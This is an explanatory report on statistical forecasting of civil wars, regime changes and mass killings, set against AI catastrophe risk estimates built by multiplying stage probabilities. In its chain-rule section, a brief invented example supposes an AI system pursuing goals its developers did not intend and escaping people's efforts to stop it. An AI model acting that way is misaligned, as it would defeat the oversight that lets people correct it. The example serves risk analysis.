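# What political instability forecasting teaches about AI risk models built by multiplying probabilities

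## What do instability forecasts and decomposed AI risk models estimate?

Political instability forecasting uses statistics to estimate which countries are likely to suffer a civil war, an abrupt change of regime, a collapse of government or a mass killing. Researchers have done this systematically since the mid-1990s. An instability model uses current facts about a country, such as its form of government and infant mortality, to estimate the probability that one of these crises will start there within the next year or two.

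There are no past catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) to run statistics on, so analysts often split the event into stages, judge how likely each stage is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. This is called a decomposed model. A direct estimate is a single probability judged for the whole event, without stages.

### The task force and its list of events

The best-known instability models began with a 1994 request from Vice President Al Gore. In response, the CIA set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of independent researchers, according to the Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first outside evaluation of the project, notes that academics led the task force as consultants to the agency. The researchers used data from open sources, not intelligence reports. Their assignment was to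 find factors and thresholds that signal a high risk of crisis about two years ahead.

The task force first defined state failure narrowly, as a collapse of central authority lasting several years. Marshall and Cole, in *The Problem of “State Failure” and the Complex Societal-Systems Approach*, report that fewer than twenty such collapses had occurred since 1955. That was too few for statistical work, so the task force quickly widened the definition to include civil wars, political crises and massive human rights violations, which also mattered to American foreign policy. In 2003 it became the Political Instability Task Force, partly because "failure" sounded pejorative and partly because most of the events it now studied fell well short of collapse.

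What counts as an event under the wider definition? Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *PITF*, the codebook for the task force's list, distinguish four types:

- Revolutionary wars are violent conflicts between a government and a political group that wants to overthrow it, replace its leaders or seize power in a region. Each side must mobilise at least 1,000 people, and the fighting must kill at least 1,000 in all and more than 100 in at least one year.
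- Ethnic wars have the same thresholds, but the challenger is a national, ethnic, religious or other communal minority seeking a major change in its status.
- Adverse regime changes are mostly sharp turns away from democracy. The usual test is a fall of six points or more within three years on the Polity index, which scores governments from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Revolutions, contested break-ups of states and near-total collapses of authority also count. Peaceful moves towards democracy do not.
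- Genocides and politicides are sustained killings of a communal group or of political opponents, with the complicity of those in power, over six months or more.

Drawing these lines takes some judgment. According to the codebook, Polity scores are reliable to within two points, so the coders review by hand every case within two points of the six-point threshold, about 15% of the cases they examine. They stopped updating the genocide list in 2010 because they judged that such killing rarely if ever begins separately from other major political violence.

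Disasters also cluster, and the task force merges events in one country that overlap or follow each other within about five years. Chile, for example, has a single episode from September 1973 to December 1976 that covers both the military coup and the killing of political opponents after it. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, the 2010 article by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues that presents the task force's best-known model, counts 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. About half of them combine several types of event. The same period contains roughly 7,500 country-years (one country observed in one year), so a new episode began in about 1.9% of them. Only 117 of the 141 episodes were usable for building the model, mainly because some countries were too new to have reliable data from two years earlier. By 2018 the merged list had grown to 171.

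### Who uses the forecasts

The task force wrote for intelligence analysts and policymakers, and its members did not expect a model to replace country experts. Goldstone (2008), in *Using quantitative and qualitative models to forecast instability*, advised officials to use both and to examine closely any case where the two disagreed, because experts tend to assume that a calm country will stay calm. How much the models influenced decisions in practice is less clear. Margolis (2012), in *Estimating State Instability*, published in the CIA's journal, acknowledged that the models were useful for warning but judged that their weaknesses kept them out of most important decisions. He wrote that leaders did not need a complex model to learn that Somalia was fragile, and that a probability alone did not describe the shape or scale of the coming crisis.

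The task force's public list of events now stops at 2018, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*, but other groups publish their own forecasts. The Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. The project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* says the ranking is intended for governments and civil society groups deciding where to direct attention.

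A second system, VIEWS, comes from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO, it issues monthly forecasts of armed conflict up to three years ahead. It forecasts both the number and location of battle deaths. Its partners have included the British foreign ministry and a United Nations commission for Western Asia, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. PRIO (2026) says that its staff have presented the work to peace missions, and that aid workers have had access to the forecasts since 2025 through the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public data platform.

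### How to read a forecast

This made-up example introduces the vocabulary. At the end of 2000, two models each give eleven invented countries a probability that instability will begin there in 2001. The last column shows what happened.

| Country | Model 1 | Model 2 | New instability in 2001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardia | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| Belmar | 40% | 90% | No |
| Corva | 30% | 85% | Yes |
| Dunmere | 20% | 75% | No |
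| Estara | 15% | 70% | No |
| Falland | 12% | 65% | No |
| Gorvia | 10% | 60% | No |
| Helmark | 6% | 45% | No |
| Istral | 5% | 40% | No |
| Jorvia | 2% | 25% | No |
| Kestria | – | – | At war since 1998 |

Each row is a country-year. Kestria gets no forecast because the models predict only onsets, which are new episodes in previously stable countries, and a continuing war is not an onset. An onset could have happened in the other ten country-years and did in two, so the base rate, the share of cases covered by the forecast in which the event occurs, is 20%. Real base rates are far lower. At the task force's 1.9%, two onsets would take about a hundred rows on average.

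The standard measure of how well a model ranks countries is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with the event above a randomly chosen case without it. The two countries with onsets, Ardia and Corva, and the eight quiet countries make sixteen pairs. Ardia ranks above all eight quiet countries, and Corva ranks above all of them except Belmar. Fifteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

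Both models have this same AUC because they rank the countries in the same order, but they imply very different numbers of onsets. Model 1's ten probabilities add up to 2.0, so its expected number of onsets is two, which is how many occurred. Model 2's add up to 6.5. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events then happen, so Model 2 is poorly calibrated despite its excellent ranking. (In practice, ten cases are too few to judge calibration. A serious check takes all the country-years with a forecast of around 10% and tests whether about one in ten had an onset.) Forecasts can also match the overall frequency of onsets but be useless for ranking. An analyst who gave every country a 20% probability would match the base rate exactly and have an AUC of 0.5.

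Suppose a foreign ministry sends envoys to every country with a forecast risk of 50% or more. Under Model 2 it sends them to seven countries, five of which are false positives, meaning they are flagged as high risk but the event does not occur. Under Model 1 it sends envoys only to Ardia and misses Corva. A user who only wants to know which three countries to watch most closely would do equally well with either model.

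The task force's forecasts had a problem similar to Model 2's. To save labour, its researchers had collected data on every state failure but only a sample of the country-years without one, so failure was much more common in their data than in the world. This method is sound if the analyst corrects for the sampling afterwards, but the task force had not. *State Failure* (King, 2005) gives two examples. The task force put the probability of state failure at 0.72 for Brazil and 0.45 for Somalia, when its own model, correctly interpreted, implied 0.11 and 0.04. Brazil ranks above Somalia either way, so checking only the ranking would not have caught the mistake. Goldstone and colleagues, who sampled their cases in a similar way, say in a footnote that their model's raw scores are not estimates of risk, and they apply a correction before using the model to estimate risk.

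A sound model can also give a country a high rank and a low probability. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that in December 2025 the Early Warning Project ranked India fourth among 168 countries for risk of a new mass killing. The project estimated a 7.5% chance of one there before the end of 2026.

### Testing on cases the model has not seen

So far the example has assumed that both models made their forecasts in advance. It is much easier to build a model that fits events already known. Suppose an analyst knows the 2001 results and looks for yes-or-no facts that separate Ardia and Corva from the other eight countries. Some facts, such as having a new national airline, might be true of exactly two of the ten countries for reasons unrelated to war. Ten countries make 45 possible pairs, so each such fact has a 1 in 45 chance of being true of only Ardia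 and Corva. An analyst who tries 450 of these facts should expect about ten to match both onsets perfectly.

A model built on those facts would have an AUC of 1 for 2001 but would do no better than guessing for 2002. This is called overfitting. The model has fitted accidents of the past data, so it does worse on new cases than on old ones. Overfitting is more likely when researchers have many candidate variables and few events, as they do when studying the onset of instability.

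The usual defence is an out-of-sample test, which checks the model on cases that weren't used to build it. An analyst might build the model on data up to 2001, then compare its forecasts for 2002 with what happened. The test is reliable only if the two sets of cases are kept separate, and information can pass between them in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the analyst might choose the variables after studying every year through 2002, then recalculate only their weights from the earlier data. Or an expert might rate in 2003 how divided Corva's politics had been in 2000, already knowing that a war followed. Both are examples of leakage, in which information from the test cases influences how the model is built and makes the test too easy.

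### Multiplying stages

A decomposed model rests on a piece of elementary probability called the chain rule. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

"P(B given A)" means the probability of B in the cases where A has happened. Here is an invented example for AI. Let A be that developers build, by some date, an AI system capable of causing a global catastrophe. Let B be that such a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and C that people fail to stop it before the catastrophe. An analyst gives A a probability of 60%, B given A 30%, and C given both 10%. Then

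0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, developers build the system in 600, it pursues the wrong goals in 180 of those 600, and nobody stops it in 18 of those 180.

The rule is exact and doesn't assume that the stages are independent. But each number after the first must be conditional on the stages before it, which is easy to get wrong. In the example, B can happen only if A does, so B's overall probability is 18%. An analyst who multiplied by 18% instead of 30% would count the doubt about A twice and get about 1.1%. The product covers only the route that the stages describe. If an AI catastrophe could happen without one of them, its total probability is higher than 1.8%.

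Many published estimates of AI catastrophe, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI systems that seek power, multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. The stages vary by author, and the probabilities usually come from judgment. An instability model normally has no stages and estimates risk directly from a country's characteristics, using weights fitted to past cases.

### Why compare them

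The two groups of forecasters use different methods but have similar problems. They forecast rare, severe events, and a missed warning could lead to a great many deaths. They have little direct evidence and many plausible causes to consider. Scholars have blamed civil war on poverty, inequality, ethnic division, oil and mountainous terrain, among many other things, and proposed routes to an AI catastrophe are about as varied. Forecasters in both fields can easily build a model that looks reasonable, but it is hard for them to know whether its estimates are informative.

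Instability researchers have been able to check their forecasts, at least in part. An instability model makes a separate forecast for every stable country in every year, and within a year or two each forecast can be compared with what happened. A decomposed AI model typically gives one probability for the whole world over a period that may run for decades. The task force also had well over a hundred recorded onsets of instability to learn from and test against, while there are no recorded AI catastrophes.

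## How well did the best-known instability model predict new events?

Goldstone and colleagues reported that their 2010 model placed 18 of the 21 onsets of instability from 1995 to 2004 in the top fifth of its risk ranking. When other researchers tested the model on the next ten years, it placed only about a third of the onsets in the top fifth. Both figures are based on few onsets. The first is also only partly a forecast, because Goldstone and colleagues had already used most of those onsets to choose the model's variables.

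### Building the model

Because onsets are rare, the researchers borrowed the case-control method from medicine, which compares people who have an uncommon disease with similar people who do not. For each of the 117 usable onsets, they randomly chose three stable countries from the same region in the same year. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, the three controls were sub-Saharan countries with no instability from at least 1965 to 1971. Using data from 1967, two years before the onset, the model had to identify which of the four countries would become unstable.

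This made the task harder because the model could not gain accuracy from the fact that Africa had more onsets than Western Europe, or that some years were worse than others. But it also made the task easier because every control country had at least seven quiet years around the date of its data, which excluded borderline countries that had just emerged from a crisis or were about to enter one.

The researchers repeated the draw to get three sets of 351 controls and tried each candidate model on all three. They used conditional logistic regression, which compares each onset only with its own matched controls and gives every country-year a score. They counted scores above a cut-off as predictions of onset and the rest as predictions of stability. To avoid picking a convenient cut-off, they set it where the model misclassified the same percentage of onsets as controls.

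The researchers tried dozens of variables and judged each by how much it improved accuracy, so a variable could be statistically significant and still be dropped. They kept four: regime type, infant mortality relative to the world average, major armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and severe political or economic discrimination by the state against a minority. A rival set of variables built around income, population and terrain did worse.

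Regime type contributes most. The researchers sorted countries into five categories using two components of the Polity score instead of the overall score: how openly a country chooses its chief executive, and how freely people and parties compete for influence. Full autocracies, such as North Korea, lack real competition for the top office and repress participation, while full democracies have free elections and well-established participation. A partial autocracy might hold competitive elections but tightly restrict who can take part. Partial democracies choose their chief executive in competitive elections, but the elections are not entirely fair or participation is not well established. The researchers split partial democracies into two categories according to whether they were factional, meaning that polarised blocs pursued their own interests and refused to compromise. Venezuela in the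 early 2000s is one of their examples of a factional partial democracy.

| Risk factor | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5–101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2–17.8 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10.2 |
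| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 | 2.9–14.9 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Conflict in fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination | None at that level | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For rare events, odds are almost the same as probabilities, so the first row means that a factional partial democracy had roughly 37 times the risk of an otherwise similar full autocracy. The intervals are wide even with 117 onsets. The interval for conflict in neighbouring states runs from 3 to 142, because only 11 of the onsets happened in countries with that many neighbours in conflict.

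The political scientist James Vreeland objected to the result for factionalism. The Polity coders treat some low-level violence, such as intimidating voters, as a sign of factionalism, so a model that uses factionalism to predict conflict may partly be detecting conflict that has already begun. Goldstone and colleagues checked this by adding direct measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which answers the objection reasonably well. But the check doesn't show whether coders who knew that a country had later collapsed were more likely to describe its earlier politics as factional.

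On the matched data, the model correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of controls. It correctly classified about 88% of onsets that began with an adverse regime change, compared with about 80% of civil wars. Accuracy was slightly higher with data from one year before the onset, and still 75% with data from four years before. This small drop shows that the model mostly identifies fragile countries and provides little information about when one of them will break down.

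### The test on 1995–2004

All of those percentages describe onsets that the researchers had used to build the model. For a stricter test they asked how an analyst would have done with the model "in hand in 1994". The procedure had four steps:

1. Estimate the weights on the variables from the sample data up to 1994.
2. Combine those weights with each country's characteristics in 1993, and rank all the eligible countries by their risk of an onset in 1995.
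3. Note where the countries that had onsets in 1995 stood in the ranking.
4. Add the data for 1995, estimate the weights again, rank countries for 1996 from their characteristics in 1994, and continue in this way to 2004.

For this test the researchers switched to an ordinary logistic regression with a separate term for each region, and corrected it for their sampling. They ranked every country with more than 500,000 people, except very new states and those already in a crisis. This gave 1,246 country-years, only about 200 of which were in the original sample. The test therefore included the borderline countries that the matched comparison had left out.

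The model ranked 18 of the 21 onsets (86%) in the top fifth and 14 of them in the top tenth. None occurred in the bottom two fifths. A random ranking would put about a fifth of the onsets in the top fifth, and would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of putting 18 or more there. The researchers also report that 81% of the country-years without an onset fell outside the top fifth, but this is barely better than the 80% or so that a random ranking would score, because four-fifths of all country-years lie outside the top fifth by definition and nearly all country-years have no onset.

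This test only partly resembled a real forecast. The weights for each year came only from earlier years, as in real forecasting, but they still gave the imaginary analyst a small advantage. The forecasts for 1996, for example, used weights that reflected the onsets of 1995, which nobody would have known two years ahead. The four variables came from the full study, with data running to 2003. An analyst in 1994 could not have known that these four would turn out best, so the test suffers from leakage.

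The researchers had made many such choices. They had tried counting the neighbours in conflict, squaring the count and setting other thresholds, and they settled on four or more neighbours because it made the whole model most accurate. They also designed the five regime categories themselves. They tested every version on three sets of controls, but this gave little protection against overfitting. All three tests used the same 117 onsets, so a choice that happened to suit those onsets would have done well in every test.

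Goldstone and colleagues noted that the model did just as well in this test as on the matched samples, and found this encouraging. But we would also expect the same result if most of the cases were not really new, and 17 of the 21 onsets were already on the list of events the researchers had worked from.

The researchers added the other four when they updated their list in 2006: a revolutionary war in Guinea in 2000 and, in 2004, an adverse regime change in Iran, an ethnic war in Thailand and a revolutionary war in Yemen. The model had put all of them except Thailand in the top fifth. A random ranking would do that well only about 3% of the time, so the result counts in the model's favour. But four events is a small sample, and with one more miss the model would have caught only half of them.

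### The next ten years

Goldstone and colleagues posted their data, computer script and lists of the model's hits and misses online, which made their work much easier to check. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed the model and added the decade from 2005 to 2014 in *The Future is a Moving Target*. The model's designers had chosen its variables using earlier data, so the instability onsets in that decade could not have influenced their choice. The top fifth of the model's ranking included 35.3% of those onsets, which works out at six of 17.

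With so few onsets, each percentage needs an interval. *Racing Horses* (Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt, 2011) criticised Goldstone and colleagues for reporting accuracy without one. The table gives 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Onsets | Number in the top fifth | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004, all | 18 of 21 | 86% | 65–95% |
| 1995–2004, new to the researchers | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30–95% |
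| 2005–2014 | 6 of 17 | 35% | 17–59% |

The intervals for the two full decades do not overlap. If the model's true hit rate had been the same in both, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 450 comparisons, by Fisher's exact test. The interval for the later decade includes 20%, the rate expected from guessing, and a random ranking would catch six or more of 17 onsets about one time in nine. The model may therefore have had no skill left in that decade, although six hits would also be compatible with a true rate of 50%. These calculations treat onsets as independent, but unrest spreads across borders, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

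A cutoff at the top fifth is arbitrary, and a few countries just below it could change the result. Bowlsby and colleagues therefore also measured the model's AUC, which uses the whole ranking, over a moving ten-year period. The AUC varied considerably and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began at the end of 2010 did not explain the decline, because the model still did relatively poorly when they left those events out. The uprisings had seemed a likely cause because they broke out in autocracies. The model treats full autocracy as the safest type of regime, so it was almost bound to rank those countries' risk too low.

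They also found that none of the model's core variables had a statistically significant association with onsets in the new decade. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because going from 117 onsets to 17 more than doubles the uncertainty around each estimated effect. By a rough calculation from the original estimates, discrimination and conflict in neighbouring states would have lost their significance even if their effects had stayed the same, and infant mortality would have been borderline. Only the result for factional partial democracy suggests a real change, because its original effect was so large that it should still have been significant.

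### Why did accuracy fall?

Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. In this process, called drift, the relationships that a model learned from old data weaken or reverse, and the unchanged model becomes less accurate. Goldstone and colleagues had noted that onsets became less frequent from the late 1990s, but if the risk had halved in every country, the model's ranking of countries would have stayed the same. For the ranking to get worse, some kinds of country must have become riskier relative to others.

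Andrey Korotayev and his co-authors found separate evidence that the relationship between regime type and political instability across countries changes over time, according to *Democracy vs Autocracy*, a summary from HSE, the Russian university where Korotayev works. The 2010 model depends more on regime type than on any other variable, so a change in this relationship would harm its forecasts the most.

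A second possibility is that the model scored unusually well in the test decade, and that the later figure is closer to its normal performance. Leakage in the choice of variables must have helped somewhat, but it cannot easily explain the peak by itself. The researchers chose their variables using data going back to 1955, so any accuracy gained by fitting those data should also have appeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when the AUC was lower. Luck may have raised the 1995–2004 score further. Conditions after the Cold War may also have suited the model, because many countries stood partway between autocracy and democracy and the model was built around that distinction. In that case the good result was genuine but reflected unusual conditions.

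Or the model may have been misspecified from the start, meaning its variables or mathematical form never matched how instability arises. The mathematical form is probably not the main problem. Goldstone and colleagues tried neural networks, which can find complicated patterns that a simple regression misses, but they did not predict substantially better. Jay Ulfelder, one of the model's designers, later held a tournament between statistical techniques for forecasting political change. The Monkey Cage's *International Security* (2012), a post on a political science blog, quotes his summary that most techniques produced similar forecasts when given the same theory and data. They separated high-risk cases from low-risk ones well, but none was very precise, and rare forms of instability remained hard to forecast two years ahead.

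Combining several kinds of crisis in one model is a more plausible weakness. When Goldstone and colleagues analysed the kinds separately, state-led discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war but had no significant effect on adverse regime changes. Conflict in neighbouring states multiplied the odds of civil war by about 17, while its estimated effect on regime changes was close to zero in the main set of controls. The combined model's weights are therefore a compromise that depends on the mix of crises in the data. That mix has varied over time, with more wars and fewer adverse regime changes in the 1980s than in other periods. If it changed again after 2004, the weights would have become less suitable even if the causes of each kind of crisis had stayed the same. Ranking scores alone cannot distinguish such a change in the mix from drift.

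A later model provides a partial check because its designers did not use the test years to choose its variables. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, used the task force's list of events and chose their variables using forecasts made from 1975 to 1999. The procedure again selected regime type and infant mortality, along with the number of years since the last crisis. They then tested the model on forecasts made from 2000 to 2015, re-estimating the weights each year from the previous 16 or 17 years.

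Baillie and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the events are concentrated at the very top of a model's ranking. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, which was around 0.02 for forecasts one year ahead. The one-year model's score fell from 0.11 in the earlier period to 0.078 in the later one, and the two-year model's score fell from 0.12 to 0.084. Both later scores were within the 95% intervals from the earlier period, and the researchers took this as a sign that their models were not overfitted and would remain reliable.

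This is a weak test because the intervals were so wide. The one-year model's interval ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so its score could have fallen by more than half and still passed. The measure also tends to drop when events become rarer, even if a model ranks countries as well as before. The scores do show that regime type and infant mortality, with regular re-estimation and one extra variable, still ranked countries much better than chance after 2000. That makes it hard to believe that the causes of instability changed completely, but they could have changed more gradually. The researchers also found no clear benefit from training the models on more than about 17 years of data. If the relationships were constant, adding older onsets should usually help, because onsets are so scarce.

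Baillie and colleagues also point out that nobody has updated the 2010 model's data on state-led discrimination since 2009. Forecasts made two years ahead for 2012 and later therefore lack a current value for this variable, and nobody can now run the model as published. Discrimination had the smallest effect of the four variables, so the missing data are unlikely to explain much of the fall.

The drop from 86% to 35% probably reflects both drift and a test that favored the model. Chance alone explains the drop poorly, but the drop overstates the drift because the 86% comes from the model's best decade and includes onsets that had helped to shape the model. Over both decades, 24 of 38 onsets, or 63%, were in the top fifth, with an interval from 47% to 77%. That is about three times the rate expected from guessing, but it is probably still too high as an estimate of how such a model would do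 on new events, because the researchers already had 17 of the 38 onsets when they chose the variables.

### The same problem in other models

Bowlsby and colleagues also examined forecasts of other outcomes, because if only the task force's model had become less accurate, the cause might be its particular variables or its list of events. One set of forecasts came from *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015), which tested whether slow-moving national conditions could predict mass movements that do not rely on violence. Erica Chenoweth was also on the team that reassessed the 2010 model, and Ulfelder had helped to design that model.

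Chenoweth and Ulfelder grouped the possible causes by theory. Some theories emphasise grievances, others organisers' resources, and others the political opportunities a regime leaves open. They compared the theories by out-of-sample AUC and by a logarithmic score, which penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. The model based on political opportunity did best. They then combined the strongest variables from all the theories to forecast major nonviolent uprisings in 2011 and 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings. The results were mixed and suggested that explanations of such uprisings should give more weight to people's choices and less to the conditions around them.

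Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems to those of the 2010 model when they replicated a model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, who had published forecasts to 2050. The two models predicted different events and much of the theory behind them differed, so a quirk in the task force's data is a less likely cause of the problems.

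## Do later conflict forecasts beat simple baselines?

Since 2011, several groups have published conflict forecasts before the events took place, which rules out the kind of leakage that helped the 2010 model. These forecasts do much better than guessing, but less well against a baseline, a forecast that takes no skill to make, such as "every country will be as violent next year as it was this year". The best models beat such baselines at predicting where violence will occur, often by a small margin, but most models have done worse than the baselines at predicting where violence will rise or fall.

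### Why continuing wars are easy to predict

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 15 are at war. A year later, 13 of those wars continue, two have ended, and two new ones have begun in other countries. A forecaster who repeated last year's list would be right about 96 countries, with an AUC of 0.92, but would miss both new wars.

Bowlsby and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. A model that used only two lagged values of a country's own instability predicted whether the country was currently unstable with an AUC of 0.94. But the onset of instability had a correlation of −0.01 with onset the year before, partly because a country whose crisis began last year cannot begin the same crisis again this year. The most useful predictor of continuing crises therefore does not help predict new ones.

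Other predictors are weaker. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) notes that structural risk factors usually change too slowly to show when a war will start. Often the only detailed data that change from month to month are records of past violence, which are little help in forecasting war in a place that has been peaceful. Countries in very similar circumstances can also have very different outcomes.

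Ward (2013) gives figures for a model of conflict onset. There were 33 onsets to predict, and the model's results depended on how high a probability had to be to count as a warning.

| Cut-off for a warning | Onsets caught | False positives | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 33 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 3 of 33 | 26 | 10% |
| 10% | 15 of 33 | 256 | 6% |
| 5% | 21 of 33 | 508 | 4% |

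Even a user willing to accept 508 false alarms would have missed 12 of the onsets.

News reports may offer a way round the problem. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh extracted topics from millions of newspaper articles and found that they helped to predict violence even in countries with no earlier conflict, according to Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*

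### The long-range forecasts

The main forecasts published in advance had different targets and looked different distances ahead.

| Forecasts | Target | Lead time | Entries | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIO's forecasts to 2050 | Whether each country has an armed conflict | Up to 40 years, 9 of them checked | One model | Conflicts caught and false positives |
| VIEWS, early monthly forecasts | Probability of political violence in Africa | Up to 36 months | One ensemble | Comparison with its own earlier tests |
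| First VIEWS competition | Change in conflict deaths in Africa | 2–7 months | 15 teams | Squared error |
| Second VIEWS competition | Number of conflict deaths, with uncertainty | 3–14 months | 24 entries from 13 teams | CRPS (explained below) |
| Leadership-change forecasts | Coups and other irregular removals of leaders | 6 months | An ensemble of seven models | Ranking of countries |

In 2009, Håvard Hegre and his colleagues built the model for the longest of these forecasts. It used poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and the history of conflict in each country and its neighbours. They combined it with population and economic projections and simulated every country year by year to 2050.

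Hegre and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, first tested their model on past conflicts. They estimated it on data from 1970 to 2000 and used it to predict conflict in 2007–2009, with an AUC of 0.937. When they counted any probability above 30% as a prediction of conflict, the model caught 79% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the peaceful cases.

In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) then compared the published forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018 and judged them "meaningful and reasonably accurate", with better results for major conflicts than for minor ones. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021), a summary for general readers, reports that the forecasts caught nearly 70% of wars at the 30% cut-off, with 3.5% false positives. Raising the cut-off to 50% reduced false positives to 0.6%,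 but the forecasts then caught only 30% of wars.

These percentages cover old and new wars together, so a fair baseline would be the list of countries at war in 2009, repeated unchanged for nine years. Like the model, that list would have missed the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011. It would also have missed the conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and listed Sri Lanka as at war after the fighting there had ended, while the model got both right. So the model added something to a no-change forecast, but these cases are too few to measure how much.

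The model's main weakness was timing. According to Nygård and colleagues, it separated countries that had a war at some point from countries that never did, but it often failed to predict when a war would start. It also had no direct measure of political upheaval, which helps explain why it poorly predicted the wars that followed the Arab uprisings.

The forecasts have also been wrong so far about the direction of the global total. The researchers expected a steady decline, and the project's web page, PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*, forecast half as many conflicts by 2050. In 2025 PRIO counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries, the most since 1946, according to CNA's *Hostilities across the world hit peak in 2025* (2026). The number could still fall over the next 24 years, but a government that had based its peacekeeping budget on the forecast would be badly short of money by now.

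### VIEWS and its competition on change

The VIEWS team has published new forecasts every month since June 2018. It first checked them in Hegre (2020), which covered July 2018 to December 2019. The live forecasts did well compared with the system's earlier out-of-sample forecasts for 2015–2017. This is good evidence against overfitting, but it does not show that VIEWS beat a no-change forecast. For 2020–2022, the system predicted near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which anyone who had followed the news would also have predicted.

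The VIEWS team therefore made change the target in its first competition. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes how 15 teams forecast the rise or fall in deaths from fighting that involved a state. Entrants could forecast for whole countries or for grid squares about 55 kilometres wide near the equator. They had data up to August 2020 and forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021, so nobody could have known the answers. A no-change forecast earned credit for a long war only if the death toll stayed level.

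The organisers scored entries mainly by squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. They also used a score that adds a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong. Every country-level entry beat the organisers' benchmark model, but a forecast of no change anywhere beat all of those entries on the direction score. At the level of grid squares, a few entries did better than the no-change forecast. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) later acknowledged in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that the no-change forecast beat most of the models on common measures.

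The models' loss to the no-change forecast was less serious than it sounds. In most countries, deaths barely change in most months, so a no-change forecast is almost exactly right, while a model that predicts a small rise is slightly wrong each time. Those small errors can outweigh what the model gains in the few places where violence surges. A no-change forecast can therefore score better without warning of any surge. The test was also short, and changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique outweighed those everywhere else, so the ranking might have differed in another half-year.

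A weighted average of all the forecasts did better than the typical entry but worse than the best individual models.

### Forecasting deaths with a range

One problem with the first competition was that each forecast was a single number. Suppose one country has a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and another has a 60% chance of two, with no deaths otherwise. The expected number of deaths is 1.2 in both, but only the first country might need an evacuation plan. In the second competition, teams therefore gave a probability distribution for each place and month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October.

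The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the forecast distribution lies from the number of deaths that occurred. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the size of the error. Hegre and colleagues published the scores of four baselines at country level, where entrants forecast the whole world.

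| Baseline | 2019 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| The last known month, repeated | 9.5 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| The country's own past 12 months | 9.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country over 20 years | 22.5 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

The choice of baseline matters. Repeating the last known month's death tolls worked well in 2019 but disastrously in 2023, when it meant forecasting the tolls of October 2022 for every month of the year. A forecast of no deaths anywhere scores the average number of deaths per country per month, so the no-change forecast's score, which was twelve times higher, can only come from predicting deaths that did not happen. The most likely source is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was extremely bloody in the autumn of 2022 and stopped with a truce that November. A model could have easily beaten the no-change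 forecast in 2023 and still done worse than a forecast of no deaths. A forecast based on each country's own past 12 months is a much harder baseline to beat.

Mittermaier and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich entered models for grid squares in Africa and the Middle East. The models first estimate the chance of any deaths in a square, then the number of deaths if there are any. From 2018 to 2023, their models beat the baselines in nearly every comparison. On the main score, their global model was about 10% better than the strongest baseline in 2018 but only 0.3% better in 2022.

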